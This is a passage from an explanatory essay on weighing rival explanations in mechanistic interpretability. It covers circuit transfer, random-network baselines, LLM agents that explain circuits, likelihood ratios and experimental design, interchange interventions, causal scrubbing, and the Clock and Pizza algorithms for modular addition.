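| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The connections in the circuit from the mixed examples suggest that the search mostly merged two circuits into one. Of these connections, 28% also appear in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The circuit's scores alone couldn't show this, because they are also consistent with one mechanism that serves both tasks. In an ordinary study, researchers wouldn't have separate circuits to compare with, because they wouldn't know that there were two mechanisms.

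Rai and colleagues then looked for mixtures within single tasks. They wrote variants of each task, for example with two people or three, or with names or single letters, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant stayed faithful on another. Across three models and 136 pairs of variants, the circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86, and in neither direction for 7.

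The seven pairs are the best evidence that one task can involve separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may contain the other or the two may overlap. One-way transfer may also come from a single mechanism that the network uses to different degrees, since a search that keeps only the top 5% of connections can drop parts that one variant barely needs. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the prompt scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The overlap between circuits fell steadily as the positions moved further apart. This pattern fits a gradual shift in how much each part contributes at least as well as a switch between two mechanisms.

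To find such differences without knowing the variants in advance, Rai and colleagues group the examples before they search for circuits. They estimate how much each connection contributes on each example, then cluster the examples with similar estimates. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, this put the two variants in largely separate clusters, although they had set the number of clusters to match the number of variants. In four of the seven, circuits from different clusters were clearly faithful to different variants. Circuits from random groups showed the same split in two. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups.

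Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses, which is all these results justify. For each cluster, the researcher can test the rival hypothesis that the network handles those examples differently from the rest. Clusters also show how two explanations that seem to compete can both be right, but about different inputs.

### What a random network would show

Some findings would turn up in almost any network, trained or not. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. The neuroscientists had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked significant by chance.

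Méloux and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer of BERT to predict whether a sentence was positive or negative, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. They did the same with 20 copies of BERT that had random weights. The probes on the trained model all did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those on the random copies, although the gap was growing in the later layers. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn that "awful" goes with negative reviews even if the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

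They also trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. On this task, BERT's middle layers did beat the random copies, though by much less than they beat a simple baseline. Including this rival therefore does not rule out every positive finding.

The significance test works as follows:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

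With 20 copies, p cannot be lower than 1/21, or 0.048. A layer therefore passes the usual threshold of 0.05 only if it beats every copy, and it fails if even one copy does as well by chance. The sentiment result neither rules out the random-network explanation nor confirms it. Twenty copies are also too few to allow any correction for testing many layers, which the salmon study showed is necessary. For BERT's twelve layers, the strict Bonferroni correction would require at least 239 copies.

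Similar artefacts affect other methods. Méloux and colleagues cite studies in which sparse autoencoders (which break activations down into supposedly meaningful features), circuit searches and causal abstraction produced plausible explanations of random networks.

They call beating a random network "a very low bar" and want researchers to test findings against explicit alternative computations. In their framework, a researcher first specifies which questions an explanation should answer (for instance, what the output would be if a certain head were missing), lists the rival explanations, and decides how to measure errors. The best explanation is the one with the smallest average error over the questions, and the researcher reports how uncertain the choice is. Testing against a list of rivals remains a proposal, because the experiments in the paper use only randomised networks as the alternative.

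### Hypotheses from language-model agents

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyVE, a system that uses an agent, meaning a language model that can take actions such as writing and running code, to explain the components of an already located circuit one at a time. The agent inspects a component's activations and states a hypothesis about what the component does. It then plans an ablation or patching experiment, runs the code and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis. It is instructed to prefer rejection if the result is ambiguous. A rejected hypothesis goes into the next prompt, and the agent has to explain why it failed before proposing another. After three rejections, the agent keeps its latest hypothesis as tentative and moves on.

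Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 small transformers with 163 components in total. Each transformer's circuit came from a known program, so the correct answers were known. The agent chose one of five role categories for each component and wrote a description of it. It also said what task each circuit performs.

| Model | Correct category | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code that ran |
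|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

These models date from 2025 and early 2026, so current ones would probably do better. The models were better at proposing hypotheses than at testing them. In a sample of 17 components, a human judge found that 16 of the hypotheses from each of the three stronger models followed fully from what the agent had observed. The experiments fell short either because the code failed or because the plan did not really test the hypothesis.

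One of the circuits computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the sequence c, x, a it gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. An attention head does this by attending equally to every position so far and averaging, with 1 for each x and 0 for anything else. An agent described this head as attending mainly to the x's. That can't be right, because a head that attended only to x's would average only 1s. A planned test was to ablate the head and see whether the output got worse, but that would happen however the head spread its attention. An agent that had listed "attends equally to every position" as a rival would have had a reason to look for a test that could distinguish the two.

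HyVE's revisions can work well. In a larger model, Llama-3-8B, Khan and colleagues had agents explain a ten-component circuit for sums of the form A + B + C. Claude first proposed that one head was a main route for carrying C to the end of the prompt. Ablating the head did not reduce accuracy, so Claude proposed instead that it was a backup for two other heads. Ablating it together with those two caused a significant further drop in accuracy. Human judges rated Claude's descriptions correct for eight of the ten components, GPT-5.4's for six and Gemini's for one. Gemini often mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it.

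Unlike Chamberlin's method, HyVE has only one working hypothesis at a time, which Chamberlin considered unstable, and the only alternatives it has are those it has already rejected. Testing one hypothesis can still refute it, as McDonald argued and the backup head illustrates. But HyVE stops at the first hypothesis that passes, so even if its agents have no bias towards their own guesses, it doesn't show which others would have passed the same test.

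A version of HyVE closer to Chamberlin's advice would be easy to build. The prompt could ask for five hypotheses instead of one, and then for an experiment where they predict different results. Researchers could also give the same component to several models and pool the answers. HyVE cost between $0.40 and $1.76 per circuit with the three commercial models. It is unclear whether these changes would improve the explanations, since psychologists got mixed results when they gave people similar instructions.

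### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

O'Donohue and Buchanan object that nobody can list every alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces this objection to John Stuart Mill, who wrote in the nineteenth century that two conflicting hypotheses may both account for the known facts while perhaps a thousand others, equally possible, are beyond what we can conceive. The physicist Pierre Duhem applied the point to crucial experiments. He argued that refuting one theory in physics does not prove its rival, whereas in geometry, if one of two contradictory theorems is false, the other must be true. For example, an experiment that refutes the theory that light is a stream of particles does not prove that light is a wave, because it might be something else. Physicists later concluded that light is neither, at least as the two sides had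 understood those terms.

Kyle Stanford, the philosopher who wrote that entry, turned the worry into an argument from history. Scientists have repeatedly eliminated every alternative they could think of and trusted the theory that was left. Others then proposed a serious alternative that had not occurred to them. Stanford concludes that our best fundamental theories probably have such rivals today. As Ruhmkorff explains the argument, these rivals must be serious, and the existing evidence must support them at least as well. Scientists may eventually think of and test them, but by then there will probably be other rivals that no one has thought of.

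*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* replies that this history shows only that people are bad at noticing alternatives when they exist, not that any particular theory has one. A theory's long stability could be evidence that it has no serious unconceived rivals if people in the field try hard to invent alternatives and can get funding for unpopular ones.

By that standard, explanations of neural networks are vulnerable, because few circuits have had more than a handful of researchers looking for other explanations. But researchers can often test a new rival the same day they think of it, because they can inspect every weight and activation. In very small networks, they can even search all the possible circuits, though these searches tend to find many valid explanations instead of one.

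### An entry for "none of these"

One reply to the objection is to list the missing alternatives as a single entry with its own probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate the problem with a food inspector who wants to know whether a restaurant takes precautions against salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five dishes she orders test positive. This result has a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen is careful, and 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000, if it is careless. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than another, is therefore 3.2 million to one in favour of a careless kitchen.

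If those were the only two possibilities, the inspector could be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But a careless kitchen would produce these results only about once in 3,000 times, so she considers a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and always come out positive. Suppose she would have given this a probability of only 1% beforehand and split the rest equally between the other two. It is now about 63 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

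Comparing the two original hypotheses more carefully would not have helped her. An entry for "none of these" is a reminder to check how well the leading hypothesis fits, as well as how much better it fits than its rivals. Likewise, a transformer doing in-context regression can be closer to Newton's iteration than to gradient descent without being very close to either.

Philosophers disagree about whether to give "none of these" a numerical probability. Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that scientists should not, and Wenmackers and Romeijn agree, because it makes no predictions and offers no theory on which to base an estimate. They use a symbol for its probability instead, which cancels out when they compare two listed hypotheses. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, they take its probability from that of "none of these", which leaves the ratios among the other listed hypotheses unchanged.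 Without a number for "none of these", however, nobody can say how probable the leading hypothesis is overall.

*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* shows what a number would do. Suppose that experiments eliminate every hypothesis on the list except the best one and provide no evidence against "none of these". The probability of the best hypothesis can then rise no higher than

P(best) ÷ (P(best) + P(none of these))

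where both probabilities are those from before the experiments. If an unlisted explanation was as probable as the best listed one, the limit is one half, however many rivals the experiments eliminated.

It seems possible to get evidence against a theory that nobody has stated, though the paper says it is hard to see how. If a hypothesis correctly predicts a result that would be surprising on almost any other account, the unlisted explanations become less probable as a group. Researchers have to judge how surprising the result would be, but they also have to judge most starting probabilities. For an explanation of a neural network, it therefore seems better to give the unlisted explanations a rough probability than a symbol, because readers can then see and dispute how much room the researcher has left for error.

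### A worked list for a "truth direction"

Suppose a researcher gives a language model short statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", each followed by the question "True or false?", and records the activations at the end of the prompt. The researcher then fits a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that is high for true statements and low for false ones 95% of the time. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the researcher proposes that this direction represents truth. The finding and the probabilities below are invented.

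| What the direction mainly represents | What suggests this explanation | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is true, as far as the model can tell | The researcher's own hypothesis | 25% |
| Which answer the model is about to give | The task: any method of answering needs such a signal | 20% |
| Whether most people would accept the statement | The data: no statement is a popular misconception | 15% |
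| How likely the statement is as a piece of text | The data: the model has read "Paris is in France" more often | 15% |
| Different properties for different topics, such as geography and arithmetic | The dataset: one label may cover several mechanisms | 10% |
| Which words the statement contains | The method: a probe on a random network could find this too | 5% |
| None of these | Alternatives that nobody has thought of | 10% |

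All six named explanations fit the 95% figure. If later experiments eliminated the other five but did not test "none of these", the probability that the direction represents truth would rise to 25 ÷ (25 + 10), or about 71%. If the experiments also produced a result that the truth hypothesis predicted and that unlisted mechanisms would produce only one time in ten, the probability would be 25 ÷ (25 + 1), or about 96%.

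Each explanation also comes in two versions, depending on whether later layers use what the direction represents. The heading includes "mainly" because the probabilities require that only one entry be correct. A direction could reflect truth and textual likelihood equally, much as ice and rivers both shaped the Great Lakes. That mixture currently falls under "none of these", but a researcher who takes it seriously should give it its own entry, with the proportions stated.

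## How to choose an experiment that separates the rivals

Researchers can check in advance whether an experiment would separate the rivals by drawing up a table of predictions, with a row for each rival and a column for each possible experiment. The table below covers four explanations of the invented "truth direction". Each cell gives a statement's predicted score along that direction.

| What the direction represents | "Rome is in Italy" | The same, but the model must answer "False" to true statements and "True" to false ones | "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" | "Belgium is larger than a teaspoon" |
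|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is true | High | High | Low | High |
| Whether the model is about to answer "True" | High | Low | Low | High |
| Whether most people would accept it | High | High | High | High |
| How likely it is as a piece of text | High | High | High | Low |

All four cells in the first column agree, so that experiment cannot separate these rivals, however many cities the researcher tries. The probe's original 95% accuracy came entirely from statements of this kind. Truth and popular acceptance differ only in the third column, so a researcher can distinguish them only by testing misconceptions. That column also relies on the auxiliary assumption that the model has learned that the claim about the Great Wall is false, which the researcher can check by prompting the model.

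### Two imperfect tests can be enough

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, published predictions of this kind for a real task. They trained language models to follow a row of three or five objects through a series of reshuffles and to state the order after each one. They considered four algorithms:

- The sequential algorithm applies one reshuffle per layer.
- The parallel algorithm finds every order within a fixed number of layers, however long the series.
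- The associative algorithm combines neighbouring reshuffles into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, doubling the span with each layer.
- The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the reshuffles so far amount to an even or an odd number of swaps, which takes a fixed number of layers. It finds the rest of the answer in the associative way.

For a series of 100 reshuffles, their formulas give roughly the following predictions, ignoring lucky guesses.

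| Algorithm | Positions whose order a probe can read at layer 5 | What a probe for even or odd finds |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 5% | Improves along with the first probe, or finds nothing |
| Parallel | 100%, if five layers are enough | Perfect after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | 32% | Improves along with the first probe, or finds nothing |
| Parity-associative | 32% | Perfect after a fixed number of layers |

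It takes both probes to separate all four algorithms. Li and colleagues also used activation patching. They altered the first reshuffle in a run, then restored the original activations for the start of the series, layer by layer. On both probing and patching, some of their trained models matched the associative algorithm and others matched the parity-associative one, even when their training differed only in the order of the data. None matched the other two algorithms.

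The main model's depth had already ruled out the pure sequential algorithm, which needs one layer per reshuffle. The model has 12 layers and handled series of nearly 100 reshuffles. Li and colleagues describe the predicted patterns as "necessary, but not sufficient" for an algorithm, so a model that matches a pattern could still be using a mechanism that nobody listed. They also knew of no earlier proposal for the parity-associative algorithm. If they got the idea from the patching results, those results cannot also count as a test of it.

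### How much a result is worth

Most predictions are less definite than "high" or "low". A researcher may expect an ablation to hurt performance with 95% probability under one hypothesis and 90% under another. The likelihood ratio then says how far the result should shift the odds between them:

odds after = odds before × P(result if A is true) ÷ P(result if B is true)

If A and B start at equal odds and the ablation hurts performance, the odds become 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06 to 1 in favor of A. The probability of A rises from 50% to 51.4%. A test whose result had probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B would move the odds to 9 to 1 and the probability of A to 90%. Shifting the odds that far with ablations would take about 40 independent successes in a row, and repeated ablations of the same component are rarely independent.

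The likelihood ratio depends on the result, which the researcher doesn't know when choosing the experiment. The expected information gain averages over the possible results. It is the amount by which the experiment should reduce uncertainty, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally probable hypotheses. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) traces its use as a criterion for choosing experiments to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. According to *Optimal Bayesian design for model discrimination via classification* (2018), it is the most popular criterion when the aim is to tell models apart. For an experiment with two possible results and two rivals at equal odds, where the first result has probability a under one rival and b under the other, it is

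information gain = H((a + b) ÷ 2) − (H(a) + H(b)) ÷ 2

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| | Ablation | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an effect under A | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Probability of an effect under B | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood ratio (A to B) if there is an effect | 1.06 | 9 |
| Likelihood ratio (A to B) if there is none | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Expected information gain | 0.007 bits | 0.53 bits |

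The better test is worth about 80 times as much as the ablation. The researcher would learn more from the ablation if it had no effect, since that would halve the odds on A, but that result is improbable under both hypotheses.

The same measure can show which experiment on the truth direction to run first. The four explanations in the table had starting probabilities of 25%, 20%, 15% and 15%, which become 33%, 27%, 20% and 20% if we assume one of the four is correct. If the predictions were certain, the misconception test would give 0.97 bits, because it divides the probability 60 to 40. Swapping the answers would give 0.84 bits, and the teaspoon test 0.72. The misconception test should therefore come first, since it comes closest to eliminating half of the possibilities.

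These calculations are only as accurate as the probabilities used in them. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* recommends simulating each theory under the planned design to check that the analysis would identify the right one. Interpretability researchers could do the same by trying the planned test on small networks, each built to use one of the rival mechanisms. A test that cannot identify these known mechanisms is unlikely to identify an unknown one.

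The calculations also assume that one of the listed hypotheses is true. Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, add a criterion for how well an experiment can detect that the models are wrong. The truth-direction table does fairly well by that standard. Its last three columns allow eight patterns of high and low scores, but only four match a row, so any of the other four would be evidence that none of the listed hypotheses is true.

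### How the inputs decide an interchange intervention

An interchange intervention tests whether a location in the network holds a particular variable, but it cannot separate rival hypotheses if they predict the same output for the chosen inputs. In an example adapted from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), a network adds three numbers. Rival A is that a certain location holds the sum of the first two numbers, and rival B is that it holds the sum of the last two. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and replaces the activation at that location with the one from a run on another input, called the source.

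Suppose the source is (4, 5, 6). Under A, the location now holds 4 + 5 = 9, and the network adds the 3 from the original input to get 12. Under B, the location holds 5 + 6 = 11, and the network adds the 1 from the original input, also to get 12. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, A still predicts 12, but B predicts 14 + 1 = 15.

A and B predict the same result whenever the first and third numbers change by the same amount between the two inputs. From (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6), for example, both rise by three. If a researcher used only runs of consecutive numbers, A and B would agree on every swap, and A could score 100% on interchange intervention accuracy in a network that works by B. With random inputs of numbers from 1 to 10, they agree on only 6.7% of pairs.

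Adding rivals to the list can spoil a pair of inputs that used to work.

| What the location holds | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 9) | Source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First + second (A) | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Second + third (B) | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| First + third | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Third only | 9 | 12 | 12 |

The source (4, 5, 9) separates A from B, but not from the hypothesis that the location holds only the third number. With the source (4, 6, 9), all four predictions differ.

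*Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* describes a neuroscience method for finding inputs that separate two models of perception. The method searches for stimuli that change one model's response as much as possible while leaving the other's the same, then reverses the models' roles. According to the review, experiments with such stimuli may be far more effective than comparing the models on data collected for another purpose. Searching for pairs of prompts on which two algorithms disagree would be at least as easy, because the researcher can run both algorithms on millions of candidates.

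Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tried the addition example on GPT-2 small, which they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. For each hypothesis and each layer, they searched for the part of the residual stream that best fitted the proposed role, so they judged each hypothesis by its best fit. The model kept the three numbers separate up to layer 4 and had only the total by layer 11. In between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the sum of either other pair, but none of the three sums fitted fully.

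The hypothesis that a location holds the total of all three numbers scored perfectly at every layer. That score is weak evidence about how the model adds, because patching in enough information to determine the answer will produce the source input's answer whatever method the model uses.

### Four words for four predictions

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) designed inputs to separate three explanations of how language models look up facts in a prompt. For example, given a list of people and the foods they love, a model can output the food Tim loves. The prevailing view was that the model uses a positional mechanism, which determines the position of Tim's clause in the list and retrieves the food from that position. A lexical mechanism would instead retrieve the food paired with Tim's name. In a reflexive mechanism, an earlier step would have already identified the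 food and stored a pointer to that word.

| | Original prompt | Source prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First clause | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second clause | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third clause | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth clause | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They patched the last-token activation from the source into the original. If the activation carries a positional signal ("second clause"), the model should answer "jam". If it carries a lexical signal ("Ann"), the model should answer "ale", and if it carries a reflexive one, "pie". If the patch has no effect, the model should still answer "tea".

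When the list had 20 clauses instead of four, the positional mechanism controlled the answers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, if the patched position was at the start or end of the list. In the middle, the mechanism accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Earlier researchers had found their strongest evidence for it in prompts with two or three clauses, which have at most one middle position.

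The design still could not distinguish a pointer to "pie" from the word "pie" itself, already retrieved, because both would produce the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the source so that its answer was "cod", which did not occur in the original prompt. A pointer to "cod" would have nothing to retrieve there, but a copied answer would still produce "cod". The model did not answer "cod", but it might have been suppressing any word missing from the prompt. To test this, they patched one layer later, after the model had retrieved its answer, and it did answer "cod". This sequence comes close to Platt's logical tree, because each experiment tested an explanation that the previous one had not ruled out.

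### Causal scrubbing

Researchers can also derive a demanding test from a single hypothesis. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to do this in 2022. If a hypothesis implies that certain differences between inputs don't matter to a component, replacing the component's activation with one from an input that differs only in those ways should leave performance unchanged. Causal scrubbing makes all such replacements at once.

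Suppose a network takes three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component D combines the results, while component C is irrelevant. The procedure works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the answer is yes.
2. For D, pick a random input with the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4).
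3. For A, pick an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) about the first number, such as (9, 1, 2). For B, pick one that agrees about the second, such as (2, 1, 9). Then randomise the numbers that each of them supposedly ignores.
4. For C, use any input at all.
5. Run the network with these activations, compare its output with the correct answer for the reference input, and repeat for many reference inputs.

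The score is the share of the network's performance that remains. It is 100% if the network's loss, a measure of its errors, stays the same, and 0% if the loss is as high as when the correct answers are shuffled at random.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. One claim named three attention heads and the checks they perform. Two further claims specified how the heads get their information. The first claim scored 88% when combined with one of these and 84% with the other. All three together scored 72%, but that figure makes the result look better than it was, because the loss rose to 1.22. A model that gave every string the same probability of being balanced would have a loss of 0.57.

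A second test concerned induction, in which a model predicts that a token will be followed by the same token as last time. A simple account scored only 35%. When Redwood Research revised the account to let information flow along more routes, the score rose to 86%. Some of that improvement is automatic, because a hypothesis under which more things matter permits fewer replacements. A hypothesis under which everything matters permits none and scores 100%. Scores are therefore comparable only between hypotheses that are about equally specific.

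Causal scrubbing can exclude a hypothesis that wrongly treats some difference as irrelevant, but not one that mistakes a feature for another that always accompanies it in the data, because the wrong hypothesis and the correct one permit the same replacements. For example, it could not distinguish whether head 7.9 attends to the repeated name or to the most recent name on Wang and colleagues' original templates, because the repeated name is always the most recent one there.

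*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tested the method on programs whose workings the researchers already knew. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers scrubbed it under 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. The error was zero for the correct order and for the order that swapped the first two digits, which gives the same partial sums. For the other orders, the error grew with the number of partial sums they got wrong. Causal scrubbing can therefore help separate rival hypotheses if researchers run it on each one.

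Causal scrubbing can also pass a false hypothesis when gains and losses cancel out. For example, a program is supposed to output 1 when its two input bits differ, but it always outputs the first bit, so it is wrong on two of the four possible inputs. The false hypothesis is that it outputs the second bit. If that were true, the first bit wouldn't matter, so scrubbing randomises it. The program is still wrong half the time on average, so the hypothesis scores 100%. The problem is visible in the errors on individual inputs. On 00, the program was always right before scrubbing and is right only half the time afterwards.

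### Tests against random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned common claims about circuits into five statistical tests.

| Test | Procedure | Alternative it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Count how often the circuit scores higher than the full model; an equivalent circuit should do so about half the time | The circuit performs differently from the model |
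| Independence | Ablate the circuit and check whether the remaining network's scores are still related to the full model's | Other parts of the network also contribute to the task |
| Minimality | Remove a connection and compare the effect with that of removing an irrelevant one, which the researchers had added at random | The circuit contains unnecessary connections |
| Sufficiency | Compare the circuit's faithfulness with that of random circuits | The circuit is no better than an arbitrary one |
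| Partial necessity | Compare the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating random circuits | The circuit matters no more than an arbitrary one |

In the first three tests, the circuit is presumed ideal unless there is evidence against it. In the equivalence test, for example, it fails only if the data show that its chance of beating the model is below 40% or above 60%. A circuit can therefore pass because there is too little data to expose its faults, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. In the last two tests, the circuit passes only if there is enough evidence in its favor. With their settings of a 90% target and a 5% significance level, it has to beat at least 96 of 100 random circuits.

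They tested six circuits. Two came from transformers built to run known programs, and both passed the first three tests. An induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The indirect object identification circuit failed all three, as did a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to predict that a war ended in a later year than it began.

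The indirect object circuit did much better on sufficiency. It was more faithful than even random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so the choice of components was clearly not arbitrary. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections with little effect on its faithfulness, so the test could not distinguish the published circuit from a smaller one.

The sufficiency test can't show what the circuit computes either, because it relies on faithfulness scores, which are the same under both accounts of head 7.9. Suppose the published circuit would pass 99% of the time under either account, and a circuit with no special connection to the task would pass 5% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds against the circuit being arbitrary by about 20, but doesn't change the odds between the two accounts. The same is true for any explanations that assign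 different functions to the same components, since anyone considering them already believes that those components matter.

Shi and colleagues' framework lets researchers choose what to compare a circuit with. If the rival hypotheses involve different components, researchers could compare the circuit with the rival circuits instead of random ones. If the hypotheses involve the same components, researchers need an experiment that tests what those components do, such as an interchange intervention with inputs chosen to separate the rivals.

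### Graded support

Biologists who build mathematical models also have to choose between several plausible mechanisms using noisy data. Ganusov (2016), in *Strong Inference in Mathematical Modeling*, adapts Platt's steps to this problem and adds a step, working out why each rejected model failed. He distinguishes a core mechanism from the particular equations that express it. Rejecting one set of equations does not refute the mechanism, much as evidence against plain gradient descent does not rule out its preconditioned versions.

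Instead of rejecting models one at a time, researchers can give each a probability and update it after every experiment. *Discriminating between rival biochemical network models* describes both approaches. A common shortcut is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which penalises a model for each parameter that it fits to the data:

AIC = 2 × (number of fitted parameters) − 2 × ln(likelihood of the data)

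A lower AIC is better. A model with two parameters and a log-likelihood of −100 has an AIC of 204. One with five parameters and a log-likelihood of −98 fits slightly better but has an AIC of 206. The difference in AIC can be converted into relative support, although *Optimal Bayesian design for model discrimination via classification* says that criteria like this only rank the models, whereas probabilities also show how strongly the data favour one over another. The larger model has e⁻¹, or 0.37 times, the support of the smaller one, which is no reason to discard it.

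Graded support is the better choice when the predictions overlap, because a yes-or-no verdict then depends on an arbitrary threshold. *Strong Inference for Systems Biology* (Beard and Kushmerick, 2009) gives an example from heart research. An influential study found no visible change in certain phosphate compounds as the heart worked harder, and physiologists concluded that feedback from these compounds could not explain how the heart regulates its energy supply. The measurements of one ratio fit a flat line, but they also fit a fall from about 2.1 to 1.8, which later data suggested. Six later studies also found that one of the compounds increases with workload. An ablation with no significant effect can mislead in the same way if the rival predicts a small effect.

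As the food inspector found, a hypothesis can be much better supported than its rival and still fit the data badly. This is especially likely to affect researchers who can run thousands of patching experiments. Suppose two wrong hypotheses differ so little that each result favours the first by a factor of only 1.01. After 10,000 independent results, the odds in its favour are about 10⁴³ to 1, but it may still predict the network's behaviour badly.

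Other evidence may still rule out a model that fits its data closely. Ganusov describes a model of the immune response that matched the data on certain white blood cells only if the cells divided about every 25 minutes, which was much too fast to be consistent with other measurements. The fit was poor with a more realistic division time of three hours.

If none of the models can be excluded, Ganusov suspects poor data or a bad question. Chamberlin would add that several of the models may be partly right. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this to be true of their three mechanisms, so they combined them in a model that predicts how probable each answer is after a patch. They fitted the weight of each mechanism on 70% of the data and tested the model on part of the rest. On a scale where 1 means identical predictions, the combined model averaged 0.95. The positional mechanism alone, in the strict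 form of the prevailing view, averaged 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every answer as equally probable.

Removing one mechanism at a time showed how much each contributed. When the correct answer was the last item in a clause, removing the lexical mechanism lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.75, but removing the reflexive one lowered it only to 0.92. When the correct answer was the first item, the reflexive mechanism mattered far more.

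Pîslar and colleagues combined their addition models by assigning each input to the model that best described how the network handled it. They could also assign an input to a model with no internal steps, which always fits because there are no steps to check against the network. Assigning every input to this empty model would give perfect accuracy but explain nothing, so they report how many inputs the informative models cover as well as how accurate the combination is.

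## Rival algorithms in small networks trained on arithmetic

Small networks trained on exact mathematical tasks should be good for comparing rival mechanisms, because researchers can run every possible input and already know several ways to get the answer. Yet researchers published conflicting explanations for each of two such tasks, adding on a clock face and predicting the combined effect of two shuffles. Others then had to work out how the explanations were related.

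### Clock and Pizza

In modular addition, numbers wrap round at a fixed limit, as on a 12-hour clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reported that a small transformer they had trained to add with a limit of 113 did so using trigonometry. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this method the Clock algorithm and showed that similar networks can use a different one.

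Clock has three steps:

1. Place each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many places apart neighbouring numbers are.
2. Multiply the coordinates of the two points to get the point whose angle is the sum of theirs: cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. Score each possible answer c by how well its own point matches: cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc = cos(w(a+b−c)).

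The right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less, but the margin is small. With p = 113, the second-highest score is about 0.998 at every frequency, so the network adds up the scores from several frequencies.

Step 2 needs multiplication. A transformer can multiply with its attention heads, because each head multiplies information from one position by a share that depends on other positions. To see what a network would do without this ability, Zhong and colleagues trained some transformers with standard attention and others with constant attention, in which every position always gets the same share. A constant-attention network can only add its two inputs before passing the sum to the MLP.

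Those networks used what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint has the coordinates

(cos wa + cos wb) ÷ 2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b)/2)

(sin wa + sin wb) ÷ 2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) × sin(w(a+b)/2)

It therefore lies on a line through the centre at half the angle that the network needs, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. The MLP can double the angle with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for an MLP, whose neurons apply a function called ReLU that replaces negative numbers with zero: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The distance from the centre carries through to the final scores:

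Clock score = cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

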